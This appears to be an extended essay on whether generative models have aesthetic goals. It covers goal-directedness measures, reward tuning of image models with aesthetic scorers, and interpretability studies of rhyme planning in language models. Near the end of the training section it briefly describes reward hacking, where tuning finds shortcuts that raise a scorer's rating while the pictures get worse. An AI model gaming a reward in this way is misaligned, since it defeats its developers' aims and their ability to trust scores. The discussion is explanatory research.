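They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle could be heading for any of the balloons and could make mistakes. Described as a device, it reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, which still allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. The table gives the length of each description in nats, and the shorter description is preferred.

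| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Going straight to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours it even more, because that balloon was hard to reach. The triangle that turned at walls is the most useful case for art. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" covers everything it did, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls". We may be similarly tempted to say that a generative model "wants golden light" when its rule is "do what photographs of lighthouses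 do".

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned back and went to the green one. The agent description took 92.14 nats when it allowed only one goal, far more than the 64.49 for the device description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description took only 30.30 nats. A generator's taste could also vary with its subject. Suppose it picks gold for 70% of seascapes and grey for 70% of portraits, and uses each of the other palettes 10% of the time. It scores 0.446 on either subject if the scorer tests for gold on seascapes and grey on portraits. If an observer pools equal numbers of both and tests for gold alone, the score drops to 0.05.

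Orseau and colleagues penalise devices for their complexity, since the rule that fits is only one of a vast number. The imitation baseline uses the training frequencies without such a penalty. This seems reasonable because "it copies its training pictures" is as short a description as "it likes gold", and we have good reason to believe it of a base model, whose developers trained it to do that. A goal is shorter when the alternative is written out in full. Orseau and colleagues say that a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. "It likes gold" is likewise shorter than a list of the colours in millions of photographs.

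### Skill and effort

A generator that picks gold 70% of the time might be trying for gold every time and failing on the rest, or it might have only a mild leaning towards it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives both the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like this one treat performance as goal-directedness and ignore differences in capability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

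GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance)

A system scores 1 if it does as well as its skills allow, even if those skills are poor. It scores 0 if it does no better than chance, and below 0 if it does worse.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was noisy, so a reliable estimate took several. They also tested each model on measuring alone, then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured as well when building as it did in the separate test.

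Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards something else. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor tower. On a planning task, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but still scored as almost fully goal-directed, because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its skills would have allowed.

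The lighthouse pictures from the reconstruction test show how this would work for art. A random choice among the eight pictures scores 0.454 on average, and the best picture scores 0.70. Suppose a generator can't produce strong contrast and always makes the best soft picture, which scores 0.61. It gets (0.61 − 0.454) / (0.70 − 0.454) = 0.63 when measured against the best of all eight pictures, but 1 when measured against the best it can make. An observer could test whether the generator has this limitation by asking it directly for strong contrast. If it produces strong contrast easily, it could have made the better picture.

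This calculation still uses chance as its baseline, so a model that is good at imitating good pictures would score well. Everitt and colleagues also tested only goals that they had stated in the prompt, and they say that their method doesn't assess goals that come from fine-tuning or are otherwise intrinsic to the model. An aesthetic attribution needs evidence about those goals. For example, if a model made a lighthouse golden when nobody had asked it to, that would be a sign of such a goal.

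A system can also respond to something that the stated goal leaves out. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When a key opened a door on the way, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

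In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Its share of optimal moves was 76.0% with the key and 74.3% without, so measuring only progress toward the goal would hardly have revealed the key's effect. Perhaps the model collects keys because they usually matter in the puzzles it learned from, which would make this another case of imitation. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough and that researchers should also examine the model's internal representations.

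### What the score depends on

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like that of MacDermott and colleagues measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with variations on the mouse example, some of which are stronger objections than others.

In one case, the grid has no cheese. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour in all three cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard complain that any agent then counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues' score would be zero in the case without cheese, but point out that zero is then also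 the highest possible score.

The measure survives this objection if we read the score as evidence. If all the options are worth the same, the formula for pᵦ gives them equal probabilities whatever β is, so the goal predicts no better than guessing. The same applies to a scorer that rates all four palettes at 0.9. With the imitation baseline, such a scorer leaves the training frequencies unchanged, and the gain is again zero. The generator may still "want" what it gets, but its pictures are no evidence that it does. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) repeat the classic result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Such a reward scores zero on this measure because it fits every behaviour equally well and so predicts none in particular.

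Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal should be. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. The generator's goal might be gold or warm colours in general. The measure can help here because the two goals predict different outputs. If gold and rust both count as warm, the generator produces a warm palette 80% of the time, but the goal of warmth predicts as much rust as gold. That goal scores 0.193 over uniform guessing, compared with 0.446 for gold.

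An observer would need new options to distinguish other versions of the goal. Nobody can tell from four palettes whether the generator aims at gold as such or at the look of old film stills, but an observer could find out more by offering a gold palette without the film look. Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse, such as whether it would run after a new piece of cheese, often amount to experiments of this kind. But one can always add another condition to the goal that no experiment has tested. The measure therefore answers the objection only for the differences an observer has tested, and it is sensible to attribute the coarsest goal that makes the same predictions.

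Their objection that the score depends on the chosen model is harder to answer. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables and on how finely those variables divide the outcomes. The next table shows how much the list of options affects the score for a generator that chooses gold 70% of the time, when 40% of the training pictures are gold. It assumes that the generator and the training pictures both divide the gold share evenly among the gold palettes and the rest evenly among the other palettes.

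| Options on the list | Gain over uniform guessing | Gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, everything else | 0.082 | 0.184 |
| Two golds, three others | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Gold, three others | 0.446 | 0.184 |
| Gold, six others | 0.798 | 0.184 |

The generator makes the same pictures in every row. The gain over uniform guessing still varies nearly tenfold, because listing more palettes other than gold lowers the probability of guessing gold by chance. The gain over imitation stays the same, because splitting an option also splits its training frequency. A finer list could change this gain if the generator had changed the proportions within a group, for instance by dropping one of the two golds. Because merely relabelling the options doesn't affect the gain over imitation, there is a second reason to prefer the imitation baseline for generators.

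MacDermott and colleagues treat one system as the agent and everything around it as the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each watching the other, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The observer then has to decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing before calculating anything, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. This problem doesn't arise for a single picture made from a fixed prompt, but it may in a long session where the user rewrites the prompt after each picture and the system adapts to the user's reactions. Abel and colleagues add that every measurement of agency depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. For an image product, the observer has to decide, among other things, whether its hidden instructions are part of the generator.

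Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score describes a relation between a system and a way of modelling it. They accept such measures as one more tool, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. Someone who follows Dennett has little reason to ask for more, since on his account an attribution is justified by how well it predicts. Two observers who agree on the prompts, options, scorer and baseline should also get the same number from the same pictures, so the score is not a matter of opinion.

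The score would still apply only to those prompts. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure can change when conditions do, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that past behaviour can reveal only so much about behaviour in new conditions. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work on its patients and always picks the one it expects to do more good. It then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment would now help one patient in five and the second four in five. In the other, the first would help four in five and the second two in five. Even an observer who knows the AI's goal can't tell which treatment it will choose. Likewise, a high score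 on lighthouses leaves open what a generator will do with fishing boats, which has to be tested with prompts for fishing boats.

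## How aesthetic objectives enter a model through training

Knowing how developers trained an image generator gives an observer some idea of whether it will show fishing boats in grey or golden light. An aesthetic objective can enter at four points. Developers can use an aesthetic scorer to choose the training pictures and again to tune the base model. A product built around the model can make several drafts and show the user only the highest-scoring one. The product can also add style instructions to the user's prompt.

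Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways in which aesthetic objectives entered an image-generation system. Baidu's engineers sorted their pictures into 10,000 categories and gave each picture an aesthetic score. They gave more weight to categories with better scores and, within each category, showed the model the higher-scoring pictures more often. Later they tuned the model on pairs of pictures to favour the one that people had preferred. A separate program, the Prompt Enhancer, expands a short request into a fuller description that covers composition and style.

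If a scorer chose the training data, even a base model will reproduce some of the scorer's preferences. Such a model would gain something over an imitation baseline taken from the pictures before filtering, but nothing over one taken from the filtered pictures.

### How a scorer turns ratings into a number

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open image data. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a linear model built on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture x into a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the predictor adds them up with fixed weights:

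r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) + c

LAION fitted the weights to 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. Only the weights and the constant c come from the ratings, so a quality that CLIP's numbers don't capture can't affect the score. The predictor also never receives the prompt, so a gloomy picture can't score higher for being what somebody asked for.

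Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, describes an earlier scorer, NIMA, built with more than 255,000 images rated by amateur photographers. He argues that taste has no single "ground truth" for such a model to learn, because it varies between people and changes within one person's life. A scorer that averages people's tastes will rate a sunset above a rubbish bin, and he expects generators that follow such averages to produce kitsch.

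Scorers also differ in what they rate highly. Baidu found that the LAION predictor rated AI-generated pictures too highly, while another scorer, ArtiMuse, gave high scores to casual snapshots of people dancing in parks. Baidu therefore built its own scorer from annotators' choices of the more pleasing picture in each pair. "It aims at beauty" is too vague a description of any model tuned with one of these scorers, because a different scorer would have led to different pictures.

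### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model learns to estimate noise, but a scorer rates finished pictures. Black and colleagues connected the two by treating denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture.
- The action is the next, slightly less noisy picture.
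- The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished picture.

This solves a practical problem. The probability that the model will produce a given picture is too hard to compute exactly, because there are countless routes to it from pure noise. The probability of a single step is easy, because the program draws each new picture from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. Training then alternates between generating pictures and adjusting the network in the direction

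average of [r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

where c is now the prompt, x₀ the finished picture and ∇ the direction of change in the network that raises what follows it fastest. Every step on the way to a high-scoring picture becomes more likely. The method gives all of them the same credit, whether or not a particular step helped.

This training involves a real sequence of decisions with a real reward, which had to be invented for the reconstruction test. But the decisions are still small changes to a whole noisy picture, not artistic choices, and the mathematical term doesn't imply that the model deliberates. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) introduces a variant with rewards throughout the process, which gives a better idea of which steps helped.

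Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the LAION aesthetics predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The model's outputs changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. When they instead rewarded small file size, the model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. A critic who saw only those pictures might attribute their simplicity to an aesthetic goal.

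Most recent work builds on Flow-GRPO, a method from 2025 that researchers have since extended to video, speech and 3D models, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). For each prompt the model makes a group of pictures, and training uses each picture's score relative to the group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / spread of the scores

*CANDOR* (2026) points out that a score then matters only in comparison with the scores of other pictures for the same prompt. If a scorer rates every picture of a lighthouse above every picture of a fishing boat, that difference has no effect, but how it ranks the fishing boats against each other does.

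### The effect on the probabilities

The usual penalty for leaving the base model behind is part of the objective that *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) sets out. For finished pictures, that objective amounts to making this as large as possible:

average of r(x) − b × average of log[p(x) / p_base(x)]

Both averages are over the tuned model's own pictures. The second, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the tuned model p matches the base model and positive otherwise. The number b sets the price of departing from the base model. The best possible p has the same form as qᵦ, with the base model in place of the training frequencies:

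p(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution p\* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

b · log Z − b × average of log[p(x) / p\*(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is the negative of another KL divergence, so it is at most zero, and it is zero only when p equals p\*.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to make two pictures of a lighthouse, which score 5 and 6, and b is 0.5. The weights are exp(10) and exp(12), and their ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4. The tuned model therefore makes the first picture 12% of the time and the second 88%. With b at 1, the split would be 27% to 73%. If the base model made the higher-scoring picture only 1% of the time, tuning with b at 0.5 would raise that to 7%, and a picture the base model never makes would still never appear. In the palette example, going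 from 40% gold to 70% corresponds to a b of about 0.8, if gold scores one point more than the others.

Real training only approximates this. Flow-GRPO's division by the spread of the scores, for instance, changes how strongly a given difference in score counts.

Other methods can produce nearly the same result. If the two pictures were equally common in a collection and the developers sampled them for training with weights exp(r/b), a model that imitated this training data perfectly would also produce them 12% and 88% of the time. A product that made three drafts with the untuned model and kept the best would show the better picture 87.5% of the time, since all three drafts would be the worse picture one time in eight. The right hidden instruction might also produce a similar split. An observer who sees only the lighthouses can't tell these systems apart, so an attribution based on them alone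 applies equally well to every system.

Researchers can tell these causes apart by turning off the selection or removing the added instructions. This restores the even split unless the model itself was tuned, in which case the preference remains. Baidu published both its model and its Prompt Enhancer, so outsiders can check how much of the style comes from the words the enhancer adds.

Even the line between imitation and pursuing a score is blurred. Black and colleagues compared their step-by-step training with a simpler method, in which the model generates pictures and then trains on them as ordinary data, with more weight on those that score well. One version discards all pictures below a threshold. Repeating this filtering and imitation in rounds raised the scores, though less than step-by-step training did.

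### Selection stored in the weights

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested how much of tuning's effect is only selection. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had tuned with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from an object detector that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Zhang and Liu generated 32 pictures per prompt from each model, using 553 prompts that were not in the training set.

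For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one picture from the tuned model was as likely to be right as the best of 4 to 10 from the base model. Given 32 tries, the base model could do almost everything the tuned model could. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. The results were different for positions, as in "a cup left of an umbrella". The base model got 16% of these pictures right and the tuned model 94%. Even with 128 tries per prompt, the base model solved only 89% of the prompts. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking, and they think successes on some prompts corrected a fault that many prompts shared.

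Using the detector to pick the best of eight pictures from the base model recovered only 41% of the gain on positions, but 90% of the gain on the other skills, such as giving each of two objects its own colour.

The reward measured how well outputs followed the prompt, so a reward for beauty might have a different effect. But base models already make lighthouses in gold light, so tuning a generator towards them looks like a case of sharpening, where training makes existing outputs more likely. The generator would then behave as if it had made several drafts and kept the best, without having made any. This design-stance description is about as short as "it wants gold light". It also implies that an observer would have no rejected drafts to examine.

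### Asking for an unattractive picture

We should learn more when the user's request conflicts with the scorer's preference. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked image models for pictures that break the usual rules of good taste. (This Guo is not the one whose group proposed the reconstruction test.) They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of ordinary photographs to ask for two to four conventionally bad qualities, such as poor lighting, smudged detail or negative emotion. Each image model made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

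The table gives scores from HPSv3, which was trained on human preferences and typically gives attractive AI images 10 to 15. The researchers scored both pictures against the original caption, so a low score in the middle column means the model did make something conventionally unattractive.

| Model | Score of the "unattractive" picture | Change from the ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 9.1 | −3.2 |
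| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned for beauty and for matching the prompt) | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| Flux Krea (tuned to one team's taste) | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.4 | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 (the same design, tuned for beauty) | 7.1 | −4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | −5.2 |
| The same, tuned to follow prompts | 6.6 | −4.9 |
| The same, tuned on human preferences | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 2.7 | −9.4 |

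In each model family, the version tuned towards general preferences made more attractive pictures than its counterpart when both were asked for unattractive ones. A language model judged which picture in each pair fitted the rewritten prompt better, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges. For DanceFlux, about 64% of the time, the picture made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the ordinary picture did.

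These results have limits. Flux Dev had probably had some aesthetic tuning already, so the comparison is between DanceFlux and a less heavily tuned model. Developers tuned DanceFlux with an earlier scorer from the same series as HPSv3, so its high scores partly confirm that the tuning worked. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on human preferences made pictures that scored higher than the base model's, but its success rate in following the rewritten prompts was not detectably lower, so it may have made the requested changes more tastefully.

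Guo, Qian and colleagues also used 30 otherwise neutral prompts to request faces with particular emotions, and had an image-text model rate how well each face matched the emotion. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for every emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.36 for sad, 0.33 for fearful and 0.27 for angry ones. Nano Banana scored at least 0.6 on all four, so a system that makes attractive pictures can still make unattractive ones when prompted.

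### Whether the resistance shows a goal

People often infer a goal from persistence. If a decorator keeps producing cheerful rooms for clients who ask for gloomy ones, we naturally conclude that the decorator likes cheerful rooms. By the same reasoning, DanceFlux has a goal of making attractive pictures, and attributing that goal to it lets us predict fairly well what it will do when a user asks for something ugly.

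But we would expect this from the training too. The researchers gave several scorers the two pictures in each pair, along with the rewritten prompt. HPSv2.1, the preference scorer used to tune DanceFlux, chose the better-fitting picture only 57% of the time, and HPSv3 only 38%. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, chose it 91% of the time. The preference scorers often reward the prettier picture even when the prompt asks for the other one. Suppose a base model makes a pretty picture 10% of the time when asked for an ugly one, the scorer gives the pretty picture one point more, and b is 0.5. By the formula above, the tuned model will make a pretty picture 45% of the time.

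The design stance also explains differences between models that "it likes attractive pictures" does not. For example, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 to follow prompts hardly changed how attractive its "unattractive" pictures were, as one would expect from a reward that ignores beauty. Guo, Qian and colleagues say the behaviour reflects what developers aligned the models to, not a technical failure.

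Still, an observer who knows the training objective doesn't know everything a model has learned. In one of Black and colleagues' experiments, the reward measured how well another model's description of a picture matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, though style was not part of the reward. The researchers suggest that such scenes are usually cartoons in the training data, or that the describing model recognises cartoons more easily. Zhang and Liu examined a model that developers had tuned to get objects, colours and positions right, with no penalty for diverging from the base model. All its pictures acquired the same pale background.

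An observer who said that this model "likes pale backgrounds" would predict its pictures better than one who knew only its reward, even though nobody trained the model to have that goal. DanceFlux's happy faces may be a similar case. In a separate test, HPSv2 chose the angry face over the happy one 70% of the time when the prompt described anger, so the scorer does not simply reject angry faces. Perhaps smiling faces scored well on the many training prompts that mentioned no emotion, and the model then produced them for prompts that did mention one.

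DanceFlux could therefore have learned to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, or only a certain look that scored well during training. It could also have lost some of its ability to make anything else. Tuning often narrows a model's range, and Zhang and Liu found that the variety among pictures for the same prompt fell by a third. The conflict test can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict attractive pictures.

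As with the lighthouse in fog, prompts for which the familiar look scores badly would help test whether a model has learned to seek high scores. If rough grey pictures score higher for charcoal sketches of a coal mine, a model that seeks high scores should abandon its polished look on those prompts, and do so more than its base model does.

Very heavy tuning can also raise the score while making the pictures worse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* warns that image scorers are prone to this problem, called reward hacking, in which training finds shortcuts to a higher score. If a model's pictures have become ugly but score highly, we can still explain them by saying that the model aims at the score, but not by saying that it aims at beauty.

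### Theory applied to a system and theory built into it

Sims's *Theory as Architecture* distinguishes two ways in which aesthetic ideas can shape an art system. An applied theory judges or selects what a generator makes, while a constitutive theory shapes how the system generates and which features it can judge. Sims compares changing an applied theory to changing the colour filter on a telescope, and changing a constitutive theory to replacing an optical telescope with a radio telescope. The test is to imagine replacing the theory. It was applied if only the scores or selections change, and constitutive if the categories in which the system judges change.

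The clearest constitutive case in Sims's comparison is AARON, a drawing program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over nearly five decades. It used about 300 rules on matters such as posture and composition. Because the rules refer to bodies and layouts, an observer can explain one of AARON's drawings as a series of artistic choices. But the rules also provide a complete design-stance explanation. Cohen found that a simple colour algorithm did as well as the rules he had accumulated over twenty years. Building a theory into a system can therefore make its choices easier to describe without showing that the system has its own goals.

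Sims classes reward tuning as applied theory "at unprecedented scale", because it steers a model's existing abilities without reorganising them. This seems right for the LAION predictor. Refitting its weights to the ratings of someone who loves restraint would change which pictures score well, but the scores would still depend only on CLIP's features.

The classification fits less well in other respects. Sims also says that changing an applied theory does not change the generative process, but reward tuning changes the generator's weights and the pictures it makes. Another system in the comparison, AICAN, learned to make pictures that looked like art but were hard to assign to a known style, and Sims counts the theory behind this objective as constitutive. *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (2024) used Black and colleagues' method to tune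 Stable Diffusion 2 with a reward based on the same kind of objective. Sims could reply that AICAN's whole training followed from the theory, whereas the reward was applied to a model that could already make pictures. But this difference in training history need not make either system's next picture easier to predict.

Goal-based explanations depend more on whether the system still uses the criterion when it makes a picture. If a product uses a scorer to choose among drafts, replacing the scorer changes its choices immediately. But replacing the scorer that developers used to tune DanceFlux would change nothing until somebody retrained the model, because whatever preference the model acquired is now in its weights.

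## Evidence from internal states and from the model's own statements

A preference stored in a generator's weights can affect a poem or a picture only through the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each output. Researchers can record and change these numbers while a model runs, which lets them distinguish systems whose finished works are identical. For example, two poets can write the same couplet even if one chooses the closing rhyme before starting the line and the other looks for a rhyme only at the last word. Only the first poet writes the line towards that ending.

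We can reasonably treat an internal state as an intention if it meets three conditions:

- It is present before the output that it concerns.
- Changing it changes the output in the way the intention predicts.
- If something blocks the usual way of carrying it out, the system finds another way.

To work as a goal, a state inside the model must appear before the last word of a line, since otherwise it can't have guided the rest. It must also affect later words, or it is a by-product, and it must lead to different steps when something is in the way, or it is more like a habit. These conditions are modest. A thermostat's setting meets them, because turning it up makes the room warmer and the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. Meeting them shows that a state works as a goal, but not that the goal is aesthetic.

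### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the model's computation with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyme. The researchers traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the same features in the original model.

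Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment intended to show that a model did not plan ahead when writing poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". But at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

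When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green". They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line they present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried injecting "green" at each position in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

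The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is better evidence of an intention than the last word alone, because suppressing "rabbit" should not change the middle of the line if the model improvises the ending.

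It is harder to say whether the plan adapts to obstacles. Losing "rabbit" was an obstacle, and the model used another rhyming word, "habit", instead. But "habit" was already active at the line break, so it may have been the next strongest candidate. When "green" was injected, the model wrote a line that made sense and led up to "green" but no longer rhymed with "grab it". Nothing in the network corrected this, which suggests that the model had no lasting aim to rhyme. This evidence is weak, however, because the injection may have been too strong to correct.

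### The same test on other models

Other researchers have since intervened at the line break in open models, which anyone can download and examine. The number in most of these models' names is their size in billions of parameters, the numerical values learned during training.

| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that took the new ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injecting a planned word | 70% |
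| Gemma 3 27B | Copying one layer's activations from a couplet with another rhyme | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | The same | Almost none |
| Small open models (up to 2.6B) | Copying every layer's activations from a poem with another rhyme | 11 of 1,260, against 4 without the change |

Ma and Rui (2026) reported the results for Gemma, Qwen3 32B and Llama in *Where's the Plan?*. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In all three models, a probe at the line break identified the rhyme word clearly more often than a probe one word into the second line. But only Gemma used the information at the line break. In the other two, the rhyme continued to depend on the activations at the last word of the first line. An observer with only the probe results would have concluded that all three models were planning. Ma and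 Rui suggest that the line break could hold information about the rhyme merely because the model attends to the word before it, even if no later step uses that information.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the small models and found no plan that injecting a word could change. When Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. A model that intended to end on the word would have saved it for the end. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, rather than tracing them back from a finished poem as Lindsey and colleagues had, so this method could have missed a plan. Copying all the activations at the line break avoids that problem, and it hardly changed the rhyme either. Jacopin thinks the results limit how far the finding about Claude extends but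 do not refute it.

A model could also plan from the last word of the first line. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the activations at that word in 23 open models. They added the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, which steered every model towards the new rhyme. But that word is part of the prompt, so changing its activations may be much like giving the model a different word to rhyme with, and a model that improvises would respond to that too.

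The words in the middle of the line are therefore better evidence. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if an internal state causes both a later word and the words that prepare for it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it would write "is" next anyway, so the representation of Austin does not count as a plan.

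Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. They deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model for a new last word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words did lead towards it. Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme and compared a line it had written under steering with one it had written without. The steered model was equally likely to end either line with the new rhyme.

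These findings may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it generated the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words before. Also, only the last few words of a line may lead up to its rhyme, as "in the" leads up to "night". That would raise Maar and colleagues' measure even if the model had no plan when the line began. Hanna and Ameisen found features for short phrases of this kind in their larger models.

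They also found a clear plan over a much shorter distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an" because it is about to write "accountant". When the researchers switched off its features for "accountant" and similar words, "an" became less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying such features by five made "an" more likely.

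One of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments comes close to testing whether an aim to rhyme survives an obstacle. They took lines that the models had written while steered towards a new rhyme, removed the last word, and let the models finish the lines without steering. Nearly 60% of the time, the models went back to the original rhyme. When the models finished their own unsteered lines, they almost always produced the original rhyme, but the experiment included only couplets that they had rhymed successfully. The aim to produce the original rhyme therefore often survived a line written for a different rhyme. But the steered lines had not suited the new rhyme especially well, so they may not have been much of an obstacle.

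### From a planned word to a valued quality

It is easy to confuse a plan to end on a particular word, such as "rabbit", with an aesthetic goal, which concerns a quality that many words could supply. In an example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers had changed only the rhyme, though a reader might take the new line as a sign that the model has a taste for golden light.

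Rhyme itself is a better candidate for a valued quality. Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen-3 for sounds, such as the ending "-ayed". In the larger models, these features are active at the end of the first line. Similar features become active near the end of the second line and stay active until the model produces one of several words with that sound. We would expect this if the goal were a quality rather than a particular word. But these models were completing couplets, and couplets in the training data rhyme, so the imitation baseline also predicts the rhymes. If a model rhymed when neither the request nor the training data gave it a reason to, it would be showing more than imitation.

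Finding a feature for melancholy would not settle whether a model aims at melancholy, because the model needs one to recognise a sad poem or to follow a request for one. To count as a goal, the feature would have to be active when nobody had asked for sadness. Strengthening it should make poems sadder whatever their subject or rhyme. If researchers then suppressed the word "rain", the model should replace it with another sad word, not just any word that rhymes.

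Earlier work tried to detect goals in internal states without asking what the goals were. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, defined the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = P(π | drawn by choosing a goal) / P(π | drawn at random)

G is the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by picking from all policies at random. If the two methods are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can also estimate G as q / (1 − q), where q is its estimate of the probability that the policy came from the first method.

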